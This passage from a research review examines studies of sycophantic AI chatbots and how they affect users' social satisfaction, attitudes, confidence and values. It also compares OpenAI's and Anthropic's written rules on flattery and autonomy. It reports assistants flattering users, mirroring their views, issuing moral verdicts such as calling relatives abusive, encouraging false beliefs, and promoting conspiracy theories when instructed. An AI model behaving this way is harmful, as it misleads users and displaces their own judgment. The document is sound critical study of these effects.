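Most of these experiments lasted one session, but Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial, the longest of their five studies, which together involved 3,075 people. In the three shorter studies that preceded it, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD). But when they discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot, they rated it well above a neutral one on both. After a single conversation with it, they also expected that it would take slightly more effort for a friend, relative or partner to understand them (0.18 SD), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.26 SD).

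For the long trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of four groups. Three groups had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth used no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. Because the model tends to flatter by default, a second step removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's answers. Participants chose from sixteen topics, mostly situations where they were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

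The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the AI relative to close friends and family | 0.19 SD higher |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 0.20 SD lower |
| Time spent with other people | None detected (−0.03 SD) |
| Feeling understood by other people | None detected (−0.08 SD) |
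| Intellectual humility (readiness to admit one could be wrong) | None detected (0.01 SD) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | None detected (0.06 SD) |

By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to the people closest to them. Their preference for people over the AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences were small, and three of the four main outcomes specified in advance showed no effect. Satisfaction was a planned but exploratory measure.

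The trial also does not show which chatbot caused the gap in satisfaction, because the researchers measured satisfaction in the surveys between the first and last, which the group without a chatbot did not fill in. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less content with their friends, or the neutral one may have made them more content, for instance by helping them better understand a friend's point of view.

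Ibrahim and colleagues favour an explanation based on contrast. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. However, the gap depends partly on how well participants felt their friends understood them, and someone who is unhappy with her friends for any reason will probably report that they understand her less, so the statistics would look much the same if dissatisfaction came first.

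### A change of habit or of priorities

Where someone goes for advice is a habit, or at most an attitude to a particular source. The woman with the job offer could ask an assistant about it at eleven at night because her best friend is asleep, and still care more about the friendship than about almost anything else. Participants in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, which is some evidence that they had not begun to care less about other people.

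Lower satisfaction is harder to interpret. People judge social contact against a standard, and three weeks of being easily understood by an assistant may raise that standard. A user might then be less satisfied with her friends even though she values being understood exactly as much as before. In that case, she would be judging her friends differently without having changed her values. The trial did not measure whether users' values changed, which would mean giving less weight to other people's needs when they conflict with their own.

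A changed judgment could still affect what she does. Suppose the woman's phone calls with her parents begin to seem tiring compared with her chats with the assistant. She then has less to lose by moving four hours away, so she may accept the job even though she ranks benevolence and achievement as she did before. An observer could easily mistake her decision for a change in priorities.

Habits could also reshape values over a longer time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice focused more on the user and less on others than the neutral or challenging chatbot's did. If a person rehearses self-focused reasons every other day and talks less to the people who would dispute them, Schwartz's circle suggests that self-enhancement would rise and benevolence would fall. This is still a hypothesis, and only the difference in advice makes it plausible so far. Three weeks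 may be too short to see such a change, and the study did not include a values questionnaire.

### Whether strangers are the right judges

*Science* published an exchange about Cheng and colleagues' paper in July 2026. In his letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that exposure to affirmation caused the changes in the experiments, but questions the use of top-rated comments from strangers as the standard for calling an AI "sycophantic". Such comments may be a poor guide to how people respond to each other in real life. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng as writing, "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically."

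In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues reply that the right standard depends on the role people expect the assistant to play, and that users often expect several roles at once. They used the judgments of outsiders with no stake in the conflict as their standard because many users see AI as a neutral outside opinion. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They concede that friends might judge differently and that nobody knows in which direction.

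Their defence is convincing for users who want an impartial opinion, and participants who called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" evidently thought they were getting one. It is less convincing for someone who knowingly seeks comfort after a bad day. The test that gives a model each side of a conflict separately largely avoids this problem. If an assistant tells a mother she wasn't in the wrong and, when her teenage son asks separately, tells him he wasn't, its verdict depends on who is asking, whatever strangers or friends would have said. But the test forces the model to answer without explanation, and in some quarrels nobody is in the wrong.

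No outsider had established who was at fault in the conflicts that the 800 people discussed from their own lives. Some participants had probably behaved badly and needed to apologise. Others may have been blaming themselves for a partner's temper, and for them, more confidence and less eagerness to make amends could be an improvement. The experiment shows that affirmation and disapproval lead to different judgments, but it can't show whether the affirmed group judged worse, because nobody collected the necessary facts about each quarrel.

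Meng also warns that less sycophantic assistants may seem less empathetic. The tests in *FIGS* partly support this. Prompting models to be factual made all of them less sycophantic, but they also failed more often to validate users who deserved it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, such failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. Feeling understood is valuable in itself, and participants in the three-week trial consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. When people feel understood by other people, they usually benefit in further ways, such as becoming more intellectually humble. The trial found none of these further benefits, and participants' general emotional well-being was no better than with the other chatbots.

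### Assistants that keep a profile of the user

The chatbots in the three-week trial stored no memory of past conversations, but many commercial assistants save information about their users. In the MIT-led study *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether such information makes a model more agreeable. Over two weeks, 38 students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models to respond to ten Reddit posts describing conflicts for which readers had blamed the writer. The models received either no information about the user, a student's full conversation history, or a short profile drawn from that history.

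Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault on the user's part 30 percent of the time without a profile of the user, and 45 percentage points more often with one. The rise was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full histories had much smaller effects on these three models, which suggests that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile mattered more than the information. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern. Neither the profile nor the full history detectably changed the behaviour of GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, so a stored profile does not always make a model more agreeable.

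To study mirroring, Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, then asked the students how closely each explanation reflected their own political views. Access to a student's history made the explanations more similar to the student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The study didn't measure whether the explanations changed the students. But it shows how an assistant could give a conservative and a socialist different accounts of the same tax, each of which seems to its reader like plain information.

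### Changes that cancel out in the average

An agreeable assistant could push different users' values in opposite directions, just as it could their opinions, making ambitious people more ambitious and devoted daughters more devoted. Suppose a share *p* of users lean toward achievement and the rest toward benevolence, and affirmation moves each person *k* standard deviations further the way they already lean. The group's average then moves toward achievement by

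$$kp - k(1-p) = k(2p-1)$$

With an even split, the average does not move, however large *k* is. If 60 percent lean toward achievement and *k* is 0.3, the average moves by only 0.06 SD, which is too small to detect in most of the trials described so far. But the two camps move 0.6 SD further apart. Researchers can detect this separation only if they record beforehand which way each person leans.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found this pattern in political attitudes. They studied 3,285 Americans' attitudes to gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, some participants talked to a chatbot that affirmed their position, some to one that questioned it and some to one that discussed cats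 and dogs. The affirming chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one did the reverse. Users of the affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The three-week trial could not detect this effect on self-ratings.

The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots present facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why selected facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. If an assistant picks examples because they fit the user's theory, the user will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if every example is true. In an experiment where people had to work out the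 rule behind some numbers, those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points (0.24 SD) more confident.

By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with an AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions on a decision closer together. Their 1,500 participants said which way they leaned on each of ten decisions, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but people with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 SD closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected them to move apart. A more sycophantic chatbot brought them together less but did not push them apart.

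Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the comparison group had no chat. A better explanation is that even a slanted reply contains some facts and objections the user had not considered. Participants also seem to have discounted the flattery, since people with opposite leanings converged more if they used AI at least weekly. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the ordinary models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on attitudes, while chatbots explicitly instructed to affirm or challenge users did.

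Some of the 30 decisions come close to a conflict of values, such as splitting money between oneself and a stranger, and the convergence was no weaker in moral decisions than in others. This is evidence against everyday assistants entrenching whatever their users already care about. But participants had only just learned of these decisions, so almost any reply could teach them something. The lawyer who plans his week every Sunday already knows the case for going home at five. An assistant that has heard his reasons for staying late and stored them in a profile has little new to tell him against them, and may simply give him better arguments for staying.

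## What 1.5 million real conversations show about handing over value judgments

In the experiments with agreeable assistants, researchers chose which chatbot each person talked to and often the topic. These experiments can show how affirmation affects people, but not how often people outside a study ask an assistant to decide what is right. Sharma and colleagues looked for such requests in a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

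### What counts as handing over a judgment

The researchers rated conversations for three risks. The assistant may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that a neighbour is spying on them. The user may leave moral judgments to the assistant. The user may also let the assistant make decisions or write messages that ought to express the user's own values, such as a text ending a relationship.

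The ratings measure only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor who could mislead a patient, even if she never does, because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness.

Each risk has four levels. The examples for value judgments come from the instructions that the researchers wrote for the rating model.

| Level | Example |
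|---|---|
| None | A user wonders whether to leave a partner who doesn't share a hobby. The assistant asks what matters to the user in the relationship. |
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates. The assistant says yes, it was disrespectful and immature. |
| Moderate | Over eight messages about a conflict around a sister's wedding, a user keeps asking whether she was wrong, selfish or ought to feel guilty. |
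| Severe | A user seeks verdicts on divorce, parenting, work, politics and money, and says, "I trust your judgment more than my own on these things." |

The instructions exclude conversations in which the assistant only endorses a moral judgment the user has already made. If the lawyer who plans his week on Sundays says that ambition is admirable and the assistant agrees, the rating is "none". The rating would be higher if the assistant added its own verdict, such as calling his colleague selfish for going home at five. The category therefore measures deference and mostly leaves out mirroring.

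### Claude as the judge of Claude

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the 110,233 that remained. To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three risks and four related conditions such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave exactly the same rating as that person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that wasn't severe.

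Fifty conversations are also too few to validate estimates of very rare events. Suppose Opus wrongly rated 1 percent of the conversations it saw as severe. Since it saw 7.35 percent of the sample, the false alarms alone would amount to

$$0.0735 \times 0.01 \approx 0.07\%$$

of all conversations, about as many as the study found for its most common severe risk. There were errors in the other direction too. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on one of the three risks.

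Mrinank Sharma, who led the project, and Miles McCain, who helped with the technical work, both worked at Anthropic. The two researchers who supervised it were at the University of Toronto. Anthropic benefits if the rates look low, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check. But the paper reports several results unflattering to the company, and the researchers published their instructions so that others could rate other assistants in the same way. A Claude model also judged Claude's replies, which is a subtler problem. If Claude models tend to treat a blunt moral verdict as ordinary helpfulness, Claude could give such verdicts and the model rating them could fail to flag them.

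### How often it happened

Severe cases were rare. The most common risk, false beliefs, was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgments or actions were less common, but each type still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases involving false beliefs daily.

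The rates vary widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one of the three risks, compared with roughly 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and under 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. The 8 percent includes false beliefs and scripted messages, so it doesn't measure the share of people who let Claude make their moral judgments. For value judgments alone, the researchers analysed 7,883 moderate or severe conversations on all subjects. If these all came from the main sample, they were about 0.5 percent of it.

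In these conversations, users nearly always asked for the judgment and seldom objected to it. Most often, Claude judged the character of somebody in the user's life. In one group of conversations about families, Claude called parents or partners abusive or narcissistic and told users they owed these people nothing, usually without asking what the users believed about obligation or forgiveness. The woman with the job offer could easily have such a conversation about her brother. Some of those relatives may really have been abusive, but ratings based on one side of the story can't establish that.

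Conversations that encouraged false beliefs usually became more extreme as they went on, but those about value judgments mostly stayed at the same level, as if people wanted repeated rulings on one situation. This is weak evidence against values changing rapidly within a single chat, and we can infer little from it about change over months.

### Why the study found no changed values

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and taken actions they regretted in 0.018 percent. They found no case of a distorted value judgment.

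A conversation counted only if the same transcript showed that the user had adopted a value or moral stance from Claude and later regretted or disowned it because of Claude's influence. People who change their minds about a value usually do so after weeks or years, and have no reason to reopen the chat and say so. The count also excluded users who remained content with the new value, however Claude had brought about the change.

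The standard for false beliefs was easier to meet, because a user only had to express the belief with conviction or act on it. Most of these users showed no regret, so the researchers would have missed most of the cases they found if they had also required regret there. They also had no confirmed example of a distorted value judgment to test the rating model on, so they could not tell whether it would detect one.

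Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation on its own, so their ratings can also miss gradual change. Suppose the woman with the job offer asks in each of her dozen conversations whether she is being selfish, and each time the assistant tells her that she isn't. Each conversation would probably be rated as mild, but the pattern that matters appears only across the series.

To follow individual users over time, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed about 138,000 conversations held between December 2022 and January 2026. The conversations came from 300 people who had requested their ChatGPT histories under the EU's data protection law and shared them with the researchers. Over that period, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation next rose from about 11 percent to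 almost 50 percent, with much of the rise after the release of GPT-4o. Users also asked it more questions about health and mental health, and more of them treated it as a companion.

A user can follow a suggestion just by accepting an offer to turn notes into a table. Longer conversations alone could also raise the figure. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3 percent of exchanges overall. If each exchange were independent, 33 percent of two-exchange conversations would include at least one followed suggestion, compared with 70 percent of six-exchange conversations. The participants were also heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each. Even so, histories like these could show whether someone's stated reasons change from spring to autumn, which a week of unconnected transcripts cannot show.

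### A rising rate and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked trends using 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, and a change in the model's behaviour should have shown up at once. Personal subjects also made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but this can't explain all of the rise, because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed, because fewer users complain about broken code as models improve,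 which leaves personal conversations as a larger part of the feedback. The share of ratings that were thumbs up rose from 76 to 84 percent over the same year, which fits this last explanation but would also fit a model that had become more pleasing.

Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to others, for all three risks. Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they regretted something they had done. So users seem to rate a harmful conversation lower only once they have noticed the harm. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it is not just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But people in distress may be grateful for any sympathetic reply, and nobody knows how they would have rated one that asked them to decide for themselves. Some may also really want to be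 told what to do.

These ratings matter because companies use human preferences in training. A preference model learns to predict which of several replies people would favour, and training then rewards the assistant for replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the highest-scoring reply from sets of different sizes. Picking from a larger set gives the preference model more influence over the result. The share of picked replies that took over the user's judgment changed little as the sets grew, so this preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour overall.

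In one example, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to a reply that ordered him to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to a reply that gave nearly the same advice but asked what seemed more doable. Most people would reasonably prefer the first reply, because when to eat lunch is hardly a question of values. The researchers also found that their grading was inconsistent, and that replies with identical advice sometimes got different grades only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". The test is therefore better evidence of how assertive replies fare in training than of whether training erodes anyone's values.

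### How often Claude supports or mirrors a user's values

An assistant can also affect people who never ask it for a verdict, by supporting the values they express. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, measured how Claude responds to such values. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. A Claude model then classified how the assistant responded to any values the user expressed. The right-hand column leaves out the 35.7 percent of conversations in which the model found no such values.

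| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations | Share of those where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude supported the values users expressed about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. It reframed values, meaning it acknowledged the user's concern but directed it elsewhere, mostly in conversations about mental health and relationships.

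To measure mirroring, Huang and colleagues counted how often Claude and the user displayed the same value in a conversation. In a second sample, this happened in 20.1 percent of supportive conversations in which the user displayed a value, 15.3 percent of those in which Claude reframed the user's values, and 1.2 percent of those in which Claude strongly resisted them.

Much of this mirroring has little to do with values in Schwartz's sense. Huang and colleagues count as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that shapes a reply, and users most often expressed authenticity, efficiency and clarity. Claude mirrors "clarity" when it gives a clear product description to a user who wants one, but this doesn't affect how the user ranks achievement and benevolence. Other frequently mirrored values, such as self-compassion and healthy boundaries, come closer to questions about how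 to live. In the main sample, Claude expressed self-compassion in 68 percent of the conversations in which the user did.

The method cannot show who mentioned a value first, so some apparent mirroring may be users adopting Claude's words. It also tended to overstate Claude's support for users who had asked for persuasive text, because Claude was arguing their case for them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the mirroring was sycophancy or a suitable response to the user's needs.

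If mirroring strengthens values, it should make people with different priorities more different, as affirming chatbots did with political attitudes. But Claude was especially likely to support community building and to resist rule-breaking and moral nihilism, and in relationship advice it particularly stressed healthy boundaries and mutual respect. This uneven support could move most users in the same direction, though it's unclear which. Community building favours concern for others, while talk of healthy boundaries might encourage the woman with the job offer to put her own plans ahead of her parents. Neither study tested these possibilities by measuring users' values before and after.

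### Whether assistants narrow what a whole population thinks

When millions of people consult the same few assistants, their views might also become more alike. Qiu and colleagues, in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), propose that a feedback loop could cause this. Models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and the next models learn from people whose views the earlier ones shaped. The paper defines lock-in as a state in which a population confidently holds false beliefs and the loop keeps them in place. In its mathematical model, the loop and too much trust produce lock-in.

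A simplified example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose 100 people each estimate what share of adults regret moving away from ageing parents. Their errors are independent and typically 10 percentage points. An assistant that averages the estimates has a typical error of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100}} = 1 \text{ point}$$

Everyone adopts its answer, and so far they have gained. Then a new version of the assistant learns from the same 100 people, who now all give the same figure and believe it to be accurate to within a point. If the new version treats them as 100 independent sources, it will put its own error at

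$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1 \text{ points}$$

The real error is still 1 point, so the assistant and anyone who believes it are ten times too confident. New evidence that the figure is wrong will now do little to change their minds. People who realised that the assistant was partly repeating their own answers would trust it less, and the false confidence would not build up.

There may be no correct ranking of achievement and benevolence, so for values the danger is a loss of variety more than an error. Suppose that with each new version of an assistant, people move 5 percent of the way toward the average ranking. After ten versions, the differences between them will have shrunk to

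$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

of their original size, while the average has not moved at all.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop and found that it reduced the variety of both knowledge and values. Variety began to fall before lock-in was complete, so a measurable decline could serve as an early warning. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how much people trust assistants and how much new models learn from AI-influenced text, which need to be tested against real-world evidence.

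For evidence from real use, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models through a free website. Drops in the variety of concepts in the conversations coincided with the release of new model versions. The researchers describe this as partial support for the hypothesis.

The main objection is that most users appear in the data only briefly. Karnam and colleagues found that in a version of WildChat with 4.7 million conversations, nearly 95 percent of the 2.6 million users had only one conversation. A fall in variety could therefore mean that a new model attracted different users, or the same kinds of users with a narrower set of tasks. If thousands of students start coming to have their essays corrected, the conversations become more alike even if no one's views change. WildChat's users also know that others will read their conversations, which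 may keep them from discussing unusual or private convictions.

The timing doesn't test the whole loop either. A new model might express a narrower range of ideas and so narrow its users' views, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. To confirm the loop, researchers would have to show that users' narrower views then narrowed the range of ideas in a later model.

In Rahman and colleagues' trial, each model's replies were similar to one another, and Conlon and Schwardmann also found convergence. Both results suggest that assistants may narrow the range of people's values. Assistants that tailor their answers to a stored profile, however, could keep people's values different. An assistant might do both, making people's reasons more alike on questions they have never considered while strengthening the priorities they already hold.

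## Which assistant behaviours could reduce unwanted value change

An assistant's effect on its users' priorities depends partly on how its developer has trained it to reply. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they train their assistants to follow, and both aim to let users form their own opinions and make their own life choices. Experiments with chatbots that question users, oppose their views or are restricted to accurate claims give some idea of which kinds of reply would achieve that.

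### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, with examples of good and bad replies. The rules here come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly to add guidance on teenagers and on false premises. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) dates from January 2026. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training material, as Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains.

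| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The assistant must not steer users toward an agenda of its own, even by selective emphasis. It should not make big life decisions for them. | Claude should respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives and help them reason for themselves. |
| Flattery | No sycophancy and no white lies | No flattery, empty validation or white lies |
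| Contested opinions | On moral questions such as euthanasia, give context and several perspectives without taking a stance. Say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. | Give balanced information and generally do not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Where the evidence is clear, say so. |
| Reliance | No relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones | Do not cultivate reliance for its own sake. Consider whether the user would endorse it on reflection. |

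OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how firmly they hold to these rules than in the rules themselves. Nobody can switch off OpenAI's rule about human relationships, but its rules on flattery and objectivity are defaults that users and outside developers can change. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI wants stricter limits on such customisation in ChatGPT. Anthropic also lets businesses customise Claude, but doesn't let them make it manipulate users against their interests.

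OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on what the assistant should say about its own opinions. OpenAI's assistant may reply that it has no opinion when asked whether it believes in affirmative action. Anthropic allows Claude to acknowledge that it has an opinion but decline to share it. Claude's answer may be more candid, but it could leave users guessing at the hidden view. The Michael experiments suggest that people shape what they say to fit the view they think their listener holds. Nobody seems to have tested whether users do this after either reply.

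Anthropic's standard for reliance is a version of the endorsement test from the philosophy of autonomy, and it has the same weakness, because a user who has come to depend on Claude for moral verdicts may sincerely approve of doing so. OpenAI's standard avoids this problem because it is based on the user's other relationships, but it would not cover someone who has plenty of friends and still lets an assistant settle every hard choice.

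OpenAI has moved away from a simple ban on persuasion. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). Under the 2025 version, if a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind, it should give him arguments for taxes. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent change that people have not chosen, since he asked to hear the other side.

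Written rules do not guarantee that an assistant will behave as intended. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Four replies to one message

Suppose the woman with the job offer writes, "I think I want to take it, but it's four hours from Mum and Dad. Is that selfish?" An assistant could reply in at least four ways.

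| Policy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Affirm | "Not at all. You've put everyone else first for years, and you deserve this." |
| Reflect back | "You want the job, and you're worried about being so far from your parents." |
| Ask | "What would you miss most if you turned it down? What would you miss most if you went?" |
| Challenge | "Think about the case for staying. There may be other jobs, but your parents are nearly eighty." |

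OpenAI gives a similar example of a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. In the approved reply, the assistant says that only she can decide and asks when her feelings began to change. In the rejected reply, it says that asking the question means the relationship is over. OpenAI therefore favours a mix of reflecting and asking for decisions like this one. The affirming reply would probably break both companies' rules, because the assistant has no evidence that she has put everyone else first.

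### Affirming and reflecting back

Research on articulation predicts that affirmation will make the woman surer of whichever view she already favours. Experiments with agreeable assistants support this for political attitudes and judgments about quarrels, but not for values.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot always agreed, always disagreed, or gave one argument on each side. Afterwards, 33 percent of those with the agreeing chatbot had changed their opinion, about the same as the 31 percent with the balanced one. But the study could not detect whether agreement strengthened the opinions students already held, which is the main effect to expect from affirmation. The researchers only recorded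 whether each student supported the statement, opposed it or had no clear stance, so a hesitant supporter who became a fervent one would count as unchanged.

After talking to the chatbots, all the students discussed the topic with a member of the research team who disagreed with them. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 percent of their exchanges, compared with 39 percent after the balanced chatbot and 31 percent after the opposing one. Affirmation therefore does not always make people more combative, and some may copy the manner of the conversation they have just had. These percentages are less precise than the number of exchanges suggests, because several exchanges came from each student.

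Reflecting back seems safer because the assistant adds no verdict or facts, but the assistant still chooses which of the user's words to repeat. The reply in the table includes both her wish and her worry. If it had included only the wish, it would have been mirroring, and shared reality theory predicts that she would have felt more sure of that wish. Even a fair summary could turn a passing thought into a lasting one if the assistant stored it and repeated it a month later.

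Telling an assistant to be neutral does not ensure that it won't affect its users' priorities. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' trial were told to be neutral, and their users still shifted briefly toward personal priorities. However, those chatbots also supplied considerations of their own rather than only reflecting what users said.

### Asking about the user's own priorities

An assistant that asks questions leaves the user to find the reasons. If people persuade themselves by searching for reasons, the assistant's choice of question can strongly influence what they conclude. Suppose the woman could think of five reasons to go and five to stay, and each has a 40 percent chance of occurring to her unprompted and an 80 percent chance if a question invites it. If the assistant asked "What draws you to this job?", she would think of four reasons to go and two to stay, on average. If it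 asked the pair of questions in the table, she would average four of each.

Being asked for reasons can also weaken a conviction. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested questions from street epistemology, a style of conversation that explores, without arguing, how people came to believe something. Their participants believed a conspiracy theory but had some doubts, rating their agreement from 6 to 9 on a scale of 0 to 10. One group talked to a chatbot that asked first for their reasons and then for their reservations. The other two groups had no chatbot, and one reflected on their reasons while the other reflected on their reservations. Belief fell in all three groups, with no statistically detectable difference between them.

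The chatbot therefore had no clear advantage over a simple prompt to reflect. The results also give little support for the idea that questioning leads people toward the truth. When another group reflected on their reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, their belief in those claims fell by about as much. Some of the decline in the conspiracy groups may be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected people who gave high ratings and then compared their later ratings with those initial ones. That would make the similar results for the chatbot and the written tasks less surprising.

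Meyer and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. This explanation fits values less well than beliefs about facts, where being unable to explain something is a good reason to be less confident. Someone who can't explain a value may simply never have had to justify it, like the students who were asked to give reasons for theirs.

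Questions also had the least effect on people with the firmest views. The researchers detected no change among those who thought it most important that their belief was accurate, or among those most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. If values work the same way, questions would mostly move undecided users. The woman is undecided, and users like her might also benefit most from thinking the matter through.

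### Arguing the other side

In Song and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 27 people (59 percent) who used a chatbot that always disagreed changed their stance, compared with nine of 29 users of the balanced chatbot and nine of 27 users of the agreeing one. The difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant. The difference from the agreeing chatbot was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p is about 0.056 on the published counts), although the paper's summary of findings describes it as significant.

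The groups were small, so the 28-percentage-point gap between the opposing and balanced chatbots has a margin of error of about 25 points. The true effect could be slight or very large. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and some students who changed their stance after a balanced or agreeing conversation might have done so anyway when asked again.

Song and colleagues interpret the extra changes as greater openness to revising one's views. Participants often said the opposing chatbot reasoned well and made them reconsider, and described the agreeing one as friendly and kind. But a chatbot that changes three opinions in five is a questionable way to prevent unwanted value change. It exposes people to objections they may have missed, which is good if they then weigh both sides, but it argues against sound views as readily as poor ones. Two people who lean in opposite directions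 would hear opposite arguments and might both move toward the middle, so constant challenge could reduce the variety of people's values even as it prevents entrenchment.

Users trusted the opposing chatbot less than the other two. This may make them less likely to accept its claims without checking, but they may also stop using it, especially since people tend to prefer assistants that affirm them. Users would probably lose less trust in an assistant that challenged them if it first stated their case fairly and then asked whether they wanted to hear the strongest objection.

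### Keeping to accurate statements

A developer could also limit the material an assistant uses, whichever policy it follows. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. Removing the model's safeguards made little difference.

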